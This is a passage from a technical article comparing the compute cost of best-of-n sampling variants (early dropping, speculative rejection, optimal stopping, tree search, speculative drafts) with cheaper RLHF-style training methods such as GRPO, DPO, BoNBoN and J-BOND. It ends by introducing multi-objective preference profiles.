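Suppose best-of-16 in the worked example pauses when each answer has 125 of its 500 tokens, scores all 16 and drops the lower-scoring half. It pauses again at 250 tokens and drops the lower-scoring half of the remaining eight. The policy generates 16 × 125 + 8 × 125 + 4 × 250 = 4,000 tokens in total, instead of 8,000.

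But the reward model now also reads the prompt and the unfinished answers at each pause, for a total of 16 × 625 + 8 × 750 + 4 × 1,000 = 20,000 tokens instead of 16,000. Because the reward model is as large as the policy, the extra scoring exactly cancels the FLOP saved on generation. If we count a generated token as 4.2 times as much work as one the model only reads, as in the earlier correction for slow generation, the query takes about 26% less work.

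To save FLOP, the developer also has to reduce the compute used for scoring. The reward model could keep a KV cache, so that it processes each token only once. Alternatively, a 1-billion-parameter reward model could do the two early checks, and the larger one could score only the four finished answers.

| Scoring method | Dropping? | Added FLOP per query | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model rereads everything | No | $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 43,000 |
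| Reward model rereads everything | Yes | $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 43,000 |
| Reward model keeps a cache | No | $2.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 62,500 |
| Reward model keeps a cache | Yes | $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ | 125,000 |
| Small model for the early checks | Yes | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 102,000 |

The result is as good as best-of-16 only if the answer that would finish with the highest score survives both checks. If the early scores were pure noise, the four survivors would be a random selection, and the proxy win rate would be 80.0%, the same as best-of-4, instead of 94.1%. The developer could get that same rate with a quarter of the computation by drawing only four answers.

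Dropping answers also saves memory. In this example, the unfinished answers take up at most 2,000 tokens of cache, compared with 8,000 for plain best-of-16.

### Speculative Rejection

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, use the freed memory to start many more answers. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Start far more answers than the GPU has room to finish, for example 5,000.
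2. Generate all of them in parallel until the memory is nearly full.
3. Score each unfinished text with an ordinary reward model.
4. Drop a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, such as half, which frees their cache.
5. Continue the others until the memory fills up again, then repeat the scoring and dropping. Keep any answers that finish along the way.
6. Return the finished answer with the highest score.

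In the worked example, an 80 GB GPU that holds the policy and the reward model has room for about 400,000 tokens of cache. The 5,000 answers fill it when each reaches 80 tokens. Half are then discarded, and the remaining 2,500 fill it at 160 tokens each. After another halving, 1,250 answers fill it at 320 tokens each, and the last 625 have room to finish. The policy generates about 910,000 tokens in total, compared with 2.5 million for plain best-of-5,000, which would need seven such GPUs to generate all its answers at once.

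Sun and colleagues tested Speculative Rejection on 100 *AlpacaFarm* instructions. One H100 could fit plain best-of-n with n = 120, and they repeatedly doubled n up to 3,840, which corresponds to 32 GPUs. With Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, they found that Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that plain best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match, at a similar latency. Some of the difference may come from the software, because they ran plain best-of-n with a standard library function and Speculative Rejection on a purpose-built inference engine.

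GPT-4 Turbo also compared the answers with those of best-of-120:

| Model | Win rate, best-of-3,840 | Win rate, Speculative Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the last row shows no clear difference.

The method gained less with the Instruct model, which writes shorter answers. Short answers fill the memory more slowly, so the method drops answers in fewer rounds. In the worked example, sixteen 500-token answers take up about 2% of the free memory, so Speculative Rejection with 16 answers would never drop any. The method makes very large n practical, but that is not always useful, as the human win rates in *AlpacaFarm* showed.

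### When a partial score misleads

All of this depends on early scores predicting final ones. In an encouraging example from Sun and colleagues, a user asks how to hack into a bank account. The best answer opened with a refusal and scored 2.92 after 256 tokens. Dropping every answer that scored lower at that point would have kept the best answer and saved 85.5% of the tokens, although nobody could have known the right cutoff beforehand.

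Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, found instead that their reward model's score for the first third of an answer correlated only weakly with its score for the full answer, even when the text stopped at a natural break. The two groups used different reward models and scored different amounts of text, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Bradley–Terry training compares only complete answers, so the loss doesn't determine how a reward model should score unfinished text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may give partial texts arbitrary scores. For example, an answer that starts by correcting a false assumption in the question might look unhelpful until it gets to the point.

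The obvious fix is to train the reward model on partial texts, but people find unfinished answers hard to compare, and most preference datasets contain none. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* considers giving the beginning of each answer the same label as the full answer. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give a partial text the score of its best possible completion.

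For deciding which partial answers to drop, the average score of the possible completions is a better target than the best score, because each answer that is kept gets only one random continuation. A beginning that leads to a brilliant answer once in 1,000 tries would rate very highly on its best completion, but its one continuation would nearly always fall short of that score. Sun and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict the average. The best completion is a sensible target if the system will keep steering towards it.

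*Re-FORC* (2025) uses a prediction of this kind to shorten long reasoning. It estimates how much the reward would increase if the model kept reasoning, and stops when the expected gain doesn't justify the extra computation. On mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, it used 26% less computation on average than an earlier method, with no loss of accuracy.

### Stopping once an answer is good enough

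A developer can also finish every answer but draw fewer of them. The system draws one answer at a time and stops at the first that scores above a set percentile of the policy's answers. Matching the 94.1% proxy win rate of best-of-16 requires a threshold at the 88th percentile, which takes 8.5 draws on average. This saves 47% of the samples, because prompts that get a high-scoring answer early stop there and leave more draws for the rest.

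Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat the choice of threshold as an old problem from economics called Pandora's box. Someone opens boxes with random prizes, pays c for each and keeps the best prize. The best rule is to stop at the first prize v that reaches a threshold τ, where τ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v - \tau, 0)\big] = c$$

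At that threshold, the expected gain from opening another box equals the cost of opening it. If prizes are percentiles between 0 and 1 and each box costs 0.005 to open, τ is 0.9 and the search takes ten boxes on average.

In practice, the distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate its upper tail from the answers drawn so far. They set the threshold on the high side while the estimate is uncertain. On 200 prompts, with four policies and two reward models, their method needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than plain best-of-n for the same quality, as measured by the reward model. The savings were largest for the strictest quality targets.

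The drawback is waiting time. At 3.5 seconds per answer, generating 8.5 answers in a row takes about 30 seconds, while the parallel best-of-16 query took 5.8 seconds. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes generating small batches as a compromise, stopping after the first batch that contains an acceptable answer.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, allow at most two batches. If the best answer so far is at percentile u, the expected improvement from N more answers is

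$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

The expected gain from eight more answers is 0.29 when u = 0.6 but only 0.03 when u = 0.9. With a penalty of 0.005 per answer, the second batch has a total penalty of 0.04, so it is worth generating only when u = 0.6. The method also adds a penalty for the expected wait, estimated from how long the first batch took, so it is less likely to continue when the server is busy.

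In simulations with stored rewards, the method matched best-of-40 with 10% fewer samples when there was no penalty for waiting. It would have saved 25% if it had known the exact percentile of each first batch's best answer, and a system that draws one answer at a time could save almost 49%. The limit of two batches and errors in estimating the percentile therefore prevent most of the possible saving. With a heavy penalty for waiting, Jacobson and colleagues reduced the combined penalty for sampling and waiting by 28% if a batch's duration was proportional to its size, but not at all if large batches took no longer than small ones.

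### Giving more samples to some prompts

A service that handles several prompts at once can move samples between them. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) gives an example with two prompts and 50 samples, in which a good answer scores 1 point and a bad one 0. The policy answers one prompt well 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. With 25 samples for each prompt, the expected total is 1.72 points. If each prompt first gets ten samples and the other 30 go to a prompt that still lacks a good answer, the expected total rises to 1.87.

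Their algorithm applies the same idea to scores of any size. It draws an initial set of answers to each prompt and estimates the distribution of scores by smoothing the observed scores. It then calculates how much each further sample would raise the expected best score, and assigns the remaining samples one by one to the prompt with the largest expected gain. Because each extra sample for a prompt raises the expected best score by less than the one before, this greedy procedure gives the best possible allocation for the estimated distributions.

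Prompts whose answers vary widely in score get the most samples. If all the answers to a prompt score about the same, whether good or bad, drawing more achieves little. The policy generates answers in only two rounds, so the wait stays short.

Raman and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of policies and reward models, on batches of five prompts with an average of 120 samples per prompt. The algorithm used 90 samples per prompt for the initial estimate. It achieved a higher total reward than an equal split in a median of 54% to 62% of trials, depending on the pair, and did better with larger batches.

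They also report that it stays competitive with equal splits of budgets 20% larger. This figure is probably a little high, because it comes from adding up the probabilities, for n from 1 to 240, that the adaptive method does at least as well as n samples for each prompt. The sum was about 150, but for a single prompt, ordinary best-of-120 would itself get about 130 on this measure, so the real figure looks closer to 15%.

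### Searching and steering during generation

TreeBoN, a method by Qiu and colleagues, replaces the answers it drops with new branches of the better ones. It starts 128 answers and generates the first quarter of each. It then keeps the best 32 beginnings and writes four continuations of each, which makes 128 unfinished answers again. After two more rounds, a reward model picks the best finished answer. The policy generates as many tokens as in best-of-128, but more of them continue promising beginnings.

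TreeBoN scores unfinished text by comparing the policy with a copy trained by DPO. A token raises the score if the DPO model gives it a higher probability than the policy does, and early tokens count most. With GPT-4 as the judge, TreeBoN's answers beat those of best-of-128 about 60% of the time or more on several datasets. Qiu and colleagues also measured a 55% win rate on *AlpacaFarm* instructions with eight starting answers, which took 6.3% of the computation. The standard error is almost three points, so the smaller search was at least roughly as good. When they used an ordinary reward model for the partial scores, most of the advantage over best-of-128 disappeared.

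This is a large saving, but it requires a DPO-trained model. The developer has to train that model first, and would have to train another for a different preference profile.

Qiu and colleagues also compared TreeBoN with an early version of Speculative Rejection, using about the same number of tokens as best-of-16. At a maximum length of 192 tokens, TreeBoN beat best-of-16 63% of the time, and the early Speculative Rejection beat it 50% of the time. Speculative Rejection had little chance to do well in this test because it started only 19 answers and dropped 30% of them halfway through. Even finishing all 19 would give a higher score than best-of-16 only 54% of the time.

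Token-level steering adjusts the choice of every token. A value function, a model that scores partial texts, rates the text so far with each possible next token added. The system raises the probabilities of tokens with high ratings, then samples one. It generates only one answer instead of n.

The extra compute depends on how many tokens the value function can rate at once. In the worked example, a 7-billion-parameter value function that rates all possible next tokens in one pass would add $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per query, 4% of what best-of-16 adds. If it needed a separate pass for each of 100 candidate tokens, it would add $7 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, twice as much as best-of-16. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* notes that earlier reward models need a pass for every token in the vocabulary to find the best one. A single-pass value function also has to be trained for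 each preference profile, and its errors can add up over hundreds of tokens.

### Drafts from a smaller model

Another option is to let a small model write most of the candidates. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, do this one reasoning step at a time. The small model drafts n versions of the next step, and a reward model that can judge single steps gives each a score r between 0 and 1. The large model reads the drafts, which is much faster than writing them, and each draft gets the adjusted score

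$$\tilde r = r + \lambda \log \frac{\pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}$$

with λ = 0.05. The system picks a draft by soft best-of-n. If its adjusted score is below 0.5, the large model writes n versions itself. A draft with a reward of 0.8 that the large model is 22,000 times less likely to write than the small one gets an adjusted score of 0.3, so the system rejects it. Sometimes this throws away a correct step that the large model would merely have worded differently.

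On A100 GPUs with n = 16, a 1.7-billion-parameter model drafted for a 14-billion-parameter one, and the system accepted 91.5% of the drafts. Multiplying the time per step by the number of steps gives about 33 seconds per problem, compared with 45 when the large model wrote everything. Geuter and colleagues report a relative accuracy loss of 3%.

Even when the small model wrote every step, a step took 1.01 seconds, compared with 1.82 for the large model, which is eight times the size. The saving was not larger partly because the reward model, with 7 billion parameters, took up a significant part of the time in both cases.

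The faster answers may not use less GPU time. Geuter and colleagues gave each model its own GPU, so their method occupied three GPUs, while the large model and the reward model alone would need two. If nothing else uses those GPUs, a problem takes about 100 GPU-seconds with drafts and 90 without.

*SPECS* (2025) also uses a small model to draft candidates, which a large model and a reward model can score in parallel. It found that the small model could finish solutions that already had high scores but almost never rescued those with low scores, so the large model is most useful for the steps where the drafts are going badly.

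## Cheaper ways to train the improvement into the model

The break-even volume rises when sampling takes less compute and falls when training does. In the worked example, the critic accounts for 8N of PPO's 20N FLOP per token. Some methods remove the critic, some remove the rollouts, and others train the policy to imitate best-of-n so that users get a similar result from one answer.

### Training without a critic

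PPO compares each answer's score with the critic's estimate of the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces that estimate with the average score of a group of answers that the policy generates for the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its score minus this average, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, raises or lowers each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, without PPO's clipping. Its leave-one-out version compares each answer with the average of the others in the group. Take four answers that score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with an average of 0.425 and a standard deviation of 0.19:

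| Score | Score minus average | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.275 | +1.43 | +0.367 |
| 0.3 | −0.125 | −0.65 | −0.167 |
| 0.5 | +0.075 | +0.39 | +0.100 |
| 0.2 | −0.225 | −1.17 | −0.300 |

With four answers, the last column is always 4/3 times the second, so the two baselines give the same information. Dividing by the standard deviation changes more, because it gives prompts similar weight whether their answers' scores differ by whole points or by hundredths. It also magnifies noise when all the answers are about equally good. The division helped a lot in at least one experiment. In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model both ways, and its single answers had an average reward-model score of 0.45 with the division and −1.13 without it.

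Removing the critic lowers the example's compute to 12N FLOP per token, or $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP for 100,000 rollouts. It also reduces the break-even volume from 43,000 to 26,000 queries and the memory for the models from 252 GB to 140 GB.

The drawback is that every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces the weak sentences of a good answer. The policy also learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score. The shared advantage seems to matter little for ordinary chat answers, since *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which REINFORCE with a baseline of this kind outperformed PPO. The shared advantage should matter more for software-engineering tasks with hundreds of turns, where one score has to cover everything the model did.

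### Training without rollouts

DPO removes the rollouts, the reward model and the critic. Its loss follows from the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

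So every policy implies a reward function for which it would be the best policy. Z(x) is impossible to compute in practice, because it sums over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy's implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

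At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 once the preferred answer is about 150 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 150 times less likely.

Each token takes 6N FLOP to update the policy and 2N to run the reference model. One pass over 10,000 comparisons of the example's length therefore takes $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, about 8% of the PPO run. Best-of-16 uses that much extra compute after about 3,400 queries.

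DPO's compute advantage over best-of-n looks even larger for a developer who has comparisons but no reward model yet, because best-of-n needs one. Training a reward model on the same comparisons takes 6N FLOP per token, compared with 8N for DPO. The difference is only $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, which best-of-16 uses in about 850 queries.

However, the DPO loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other, so training can reduce the loss while making both answers less likely. Gui and colleagues call this the main flaw of methods like DPO. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and in their experiments it tended to go to very long ones.

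### 730 GPU-hours against 65

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how much GPU time a developer can save by training on existing answers. They started from a supervised model with 8 billion parameters and gave each method about 100,000 samples. A reward model scored the existing answers, and three methods used the scores in different ways:

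- Filtering trains only on answers that score above average.
- Reward-weighted regression trains on all answers but gives high-scoring ones more weight.
- Conditional alignment writes the score into the prompt, so that the model learns what answers with each score look like. In use, the prompt asks for a score of 5.0, although most training answers scored between −2.5 and 2.5.

GPT-4 then rated the answers to 160 prompts from two sets, on a scale from 1 to 10:

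| Method | A100 GPU-hours | Vicuna questions | MT-Bench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 6.62 | 6.29 |
| Filtering | 27.5 | 6.33 | 5.78 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 64 | 5.93 | 5.31 |
| Conditional alignment | 65 | 7.65 | 6.47 |
| PPO | 730 | 7.42 | 6.62 |

Conditional alignment did about as well as PPO while using 9% of PPO's GPU time, and human reviewers also ranked the two about equal. The reviewers judged content, clarity and tone but did not check whether the answers were true. The two cheaper alternatives got lower ratings than the supervised model, although the reviewers ranked filtering slightly above it.

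The elevenfold difference in GPU time is partly a result of slow software. The paper acknowledges that its PPO system was not fully optimized: it generated answers without several known speedups, such as asynchronous generation. It also spread an 8-billion-parameter model over 12 machines, in a layout meant for much larger models. The run used 0.0073 GPU-hours per rollout, while the later OpenRLHF timings for a 7-billion-parameter model come to about 0.002 on similar chips. At that speed, 100,000 rollouts would take about 200 GPU-hours, three times as long as conditional alignment instead of eleven. (Answer lengths may differ, so this is a rough estimate.)

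### Training on best-of-n outputs

The three offline methods learned from answers already in the datasets. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead trains the policy on its own best answers. If the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, generating and scoring them takes 4N FLOP per token, and training on the best one takes 6N. Averaged over all eight answers, that is (8 × 4N + 6N) / 8 = 4.75N per token. For 100,000 answers, the total is $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute for the PPO run.

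With unlimited data, training a model on the best of eight answers would reproduce best-of-8 exactly, but in practice it keeps little of the gain. Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model this way, and in *AlpacaFarm*, a version called expert iteration gained less than best-of-n or PPO. The training uses only one of every eight answers.

The BoNBoN loss, which Gui and colleagues designed to fix this, also uses the worst answer. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by $nF^{n-1}$, so a perfect imitation of it must change the log-probabilities of the best and worst answers by amounts that differ by $(n-1)(\log F_{\text{best}} - \log F_{\text{worst}})$. Averaged over random draws, this is

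$$(n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

For n = 8, the target is 18.15 nats. The loss is the squared distance from that target plus an imitation term for the best answer. The imitation term stops training from making both answers less likely. The target follows from n, so the developer doesn't have to search for the right strength of the KL penalty.

On dialogue prompts, single answers from the BoNBoN-trained model beat the starting model's answers about 85% of the time. Best-of-8 sampling would in theory win 88.9% of the time, so BoNBoN kept about nine tenths of the gain over 50%. DPO runs with similar win rates nearly doubled the length of the answers. But the same reward model picked the training answers and judged the results, so these win rates measure how well the trained model imitates best-of-n, not whether people would like its answers.

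Training took about three hours on six GPUs, but the sampling was a large job by comparison. It produced eight answers for each of 107,000 dialogues, or about 850,000 in total, more than eight times as many as in the example's PPO run.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) keeps PPO but changes its reward to the probability that best-of-n would return the answer. That probability depends on the answer's score only through the percentile F. The developer estimates F before training by sampling answers to each training prompt from the reference model and scoring them. Estimates from 200 answers per prompt hardly differed from those from 600. Using 32 answers per prompt took ten minutes on one A100 for a small model, and the trained policy did nearly as well as with more answers.

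This adds to the compute PPO needs. For 5,000 prompts, generating 32 extra answers each would take a third as much compute as the PPO run in the worked example, and generating 200 would take twice as much as the run. The compute does not grow with n, though, so imitating best-of-100 takes no more than imitating best-of-4. Several training runs can also use the same estimates.

On Reddit summaries, with n = 100, the variational policy came closer to actual best-of-n sampling than the other trained policies did, but did not match it. In one example from the paper, a larger reward model scored the starting model's summary 3.08, PPO's 4.59, the variational policy's 6.79 and best-of-n's 9.18.

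### Repeated imitation

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a policy that imitates best-of-n perfectly after one round is only as good as best-of-n with the original model. BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, gets past this limit by repeating the imitation. Best-of-2 from a policy that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4 from the original, so ten such rounds reach best-of-1,024 without ever drawing 1,024 samples for a single prompt.

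The practical version, J-BOND, works like this for each prompt:

1. The policy writes one answer, and an older, slowly updated copy of it, called the anchor, writes two.
2. The policy learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers.
3. If the policy's own answer scores below both of the anchor's, it gets a reward of −log 16, and otherwise 0. Training then makes poor answers less likely.
4. The anchor's weights move a small step towards the policy's, 2% in the main experiments.

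The value −log 16 makes the crude reward correct on average for a median answer. Such an answer scores below both of the anchor's answers a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −log(16)/4 = log 0.5, the logarithm of its percentile. An earlier version of BOND estimated percentiles from 16 samples per prompt, so switching to two samples removed most of the sampling.

The second and third steps compensate for each other's weaknesses, because imitation alone spreads the policy over too many kinds of answer and the reward alone can leave it with too few. In a summarization test, combining them raised the answers' percentiles about as much as the reward alone did, and more than imitation alone did.

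On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than leave-one-out REINFORCE did with any of four KL penalties. Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several related models. The developer doesn't need to choose n in advance but has to decide when to stop training, because the reward keeps rising with every round and overoptimization remains possible.

The table compares the compute for these methods in the worked example. It gives each method 100,000 generated answers, except DPO, which uses 10,000 existing comparisons:

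| Method | FLOP per token | Training (FLOP) | Break-even with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20N | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 43,000 |
| GRPO or leave-one-out REINFORCE | 12N | $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 26,000 |
| J-BOND | 8.7N | $6.1 \times 10^{18}$ | 18,000 |
| BoNBoN, n = 8 | 6N | $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 13,000 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, n = 8 | 4.75N | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 10,000 |
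| DPO | 8N | $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ | 3,400 |

The last column makes the imitation methods look better than they are. BoNBoN with n = 8 imitates best-of-8, which adds half as much computation per query as best-of-16. Compared with best-of-8, BoNBoN breaks even after about 26,000 queries.

### Where PPO still does better

Amini and colleagues ran four training methods on the same task, which was to make GPT-2 write positive movie reviews, and varied the strength of the KL constraint. They then looked for the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beat on both reward and KL divergence. The table shows each method's share of the front, with reward measured in two ways:

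| Method | Measured by win rate | Measured by average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

PPO had a higher average reward than DPO but a lower win rate. On Reddit summaries, PPO had a clearer advantage. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at low sampling temperatures, where a model sticks to its most likely words. At temperatures of 0.75 and 1, they did much worse than PPO, and their average rewards fell close to or below the starting model's. This is likely because neither method trains on answers from the changed policy, so training doesn't correct the new mistakes the policy makes when it samples more freely.

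Gui and colleagues accept that methods that use fresh rollouts seem to perform considerably better, but suggest that the gap may be artificial. Best-of-n is close to optimal for its KL divergence, and a model can learn to imitate it from a fixed set of samples. In their experiments, training on the model's own best and worst answers worked much better than training on the pairs that came with the dataset, so part of DPO's usual deficit may come from using other models' answers. But they did not compare BoNBoN with PPO, and BoNBoN mostly did worse in the tests that compared the two.

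These results don't show that PPO needs its critic. Variational best-of-n does better than ordinary PPO with the same training loop and a different reward, and leave-one-out REINFORCE, which has no critic, reportedly does better than PPO too. The advantage over offline methods seems to come from fresh rollouts, which GRPO also uses. *Is it RL or Data?* supports this, since it found that GRPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

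### Training a policy for later selection

A developer can also pay for both training and sampling by using best-of-n on the trained policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning prepares a policy badly for this because it maximises the average score. For example, a policy might be able to answer a prompt in a cautious style, which always scores 0.6, or an inventive style, which scores 1.0 one time in five and 0.3 otherwise. The inventive style averages 0.44, so training removes it. But the best of 16 inventive answers averages 0.98, while the best of 16 cautious ones still scores 0.6.

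*The Best of N Worlds* found that best-of-n with large n did worse after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards than before it. Training the model to maximize the reward of its best answer out of k helped on programming tasks, but only when the reward was graded rather than pass or fail.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed way of using a model's samples, the best policy solves the usual KL-penalised objective with a transformed reward. The method first replaces each score with its percentile among the reference model's answers to that prompt. It then applies a function chosen for the sampling procedure, such as best-of-4, and runs ordinary reinforcement learning. When the trained policy and the reference model used the same sampling procedure, this improved the win rate by up to 3–8% compared with other training methods.

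Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, multiply each rollout's advantage by $nF^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of samples in best-of-n and $F$ is the fraction of rollouts that score lower. Best-of-n changes a rollout's probability by the same factor, so the highest-scoring rollouts count most. $F$ is estimated from the ranks of the rollouts already in the batch, so the calculation needs no extra samples.

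They tested this version only on models that generate proteins, with a formula as the reward. In one task, ordinary training gave an average reward of 7.3 for a single sample and 8.9 for the best of 32, while a model trained for best-of-2 got 5.4 and 10.0, respectively. In another task, ordinary training got stuck on a safe but mediocre kind of protein, and the models trained for best-of-n did better even with a single sample. They also trained a language model on mathematics problems for pass@64, using a related weighting. This raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 59.8% to 67.6%, but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%.

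Most objectives of this type need about as many rollouts per prompt in training as in use, which is expensive for best-of-256. Li, Qian and Mou estimate the best of many answers from fewer. They fit the upper tail of a normal distribution to the best quarter of 64 rollouts. If those 16 scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the expected best of 128 answers is about 7.7. Training then favours rollouts that would raise this estimate. The table gives average reward-model scores on 250 prompts, including their own implementation of the rank weighting of Ousherovitch and Tewari:

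| Training | One answer | Best of 16 | Best of 64 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | −1.13 | 8.40 | 11.03 | 13.27 |
| Rank weighting | −0.80 | 8.76 | 11.40 | 13.48 |
| GRPO with the division | 0.45 | 9.28 | 12.00 | 14.21 |
| Tail estimate | 0.58 | 9.88 | 12.57 | 14.75 |

By interpolation between the reported results, the tail-trained policy needs about 100 answers to match best-of-256 from plain GRPO, and about 180 to match best-of-256 from GRPO with the division. It also gives the best single answers, so training for selection did not reduce single-answer quality here. Much of the improvement over plain GRPO doesn't require a special objective, though, since the division alone beats the rank weighting at every n.

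The scores come from the reward model used in training. When DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged the selected answers at n = 128, it chose the tail-trained policy's answer over plain GRPO's in 61% of 250 comparisons, and over the answer from GRPO with the division in 54%. The standard error is about three percentage points, so the 54% result could be due to chance.

### Combining methods and reusing training runs

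Large developers usually combine these methods. Lambert describes post-training as many rounds in which developers generate new answers, score them with a reward model or a language model, and then use them for DPO, PPO or rejection sampling. DeepSeek-R1's training, for example, had a stage of rejection-sampling fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning.

The main change in 2026 is multi-teacher distillation, which Lambert traces to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The developer starts from one supervised model and uses reinforcement learning to train several specialists from it, each in a different field, such as mathematics or programming. A single student model then learns from all of them. It writes its own answers, the specialist in the relevant field computes the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities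 towards the specialist's. DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and, according to Lambert, the latest GPT models use this method.

Distillation takes about 10N FLOP per token, counted like the other methods and assuming the teacher is the same size as the student. Generation and the teacher's pass take 2N each, and the update takes 6N. That is half the compute of PPO, and the student gets information about every token instead of one score per answer. But the specialists must first be trained with reinforcement learning, so the method still requires that compute. It should help most when a developer wants to improve one skill, because only that specialist needs a new reinforcement learning run before the next distillation.

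A developer may also be able to get a better model from a finished run. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combine two saved checkpoints of the same run, one accurate and one that writes shorter answers. They calculate how each checkpoint's weights differ from those at the start of the run and split the accurate checkpoint's changes into components. The new model keeps the largest components, which make up about 95% of the change by sum of squares, and takes the rest from the other checkpoint. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this took about 40 seconds on one GPU, with no further training.

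The combined model scored 54.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.8% for the best of the run's 19 tested checkpoints. The test has 30 problems and each model answered them four times, so the difference is four correct answers out of 120. Chance is a less likely explanation because accuracy improved on each of nine mathematics benchmarks, raising the average from 53.3% to 55.3%, and the answers became 5% shorter. On a programming benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over the best checkpoint was only 0.9 points.

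These runs used answer checkers and program tests as rewards. With a learned reward model, later checkpoints may already be overoptimized, and nobody has shown whether combining them would keep the real improvements or the errors.

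## Serving many preference profiles

The comparison so far has covered one preference profile. A developer who serves several profiles with PPO pays for a training run for each, and there can be a lot of them. Suppose M reward models each score one objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, and a profile gives each objective a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If the weights come in steps of 1/k, choosing a profile means dividing k equal units among M objectives. The number of ways to do that is

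$$\binom{k+M-1}{M-1}$$

If the objectives' weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives give 11 profiles, three give 66, four give 286 and five give 1,001. The developer can choose a larger step, though, and few users could say whether they want 30% humour or 40%. With steps of 0.25, three objectives give only 15 profiles.

### Why PPO has to start again

The profile enters PPO through the reward, which becomes a weighted sum:

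$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the critic predicted a reward of 0.55. Under a profile that weights helpfulness at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2, the reward is 0.76, so the advantage is +0.21 and the update makes the answer more likely. Under a profile with the weights reversed, the reward is 0.34, so the advantage is −0.21 and the update makes the same answer less likely. After thousands of such updates, the developer cannot separate the changes to the policy that depended on the profile from those that did not.

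Multi-objective RLHF aligns a language model with several objectives, weighted to suit different users. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that developers usually have fewer than five objectives, but users might want any number of weightings. Several methods therefore train once per objective, or only once in total, instead of once per weighting.

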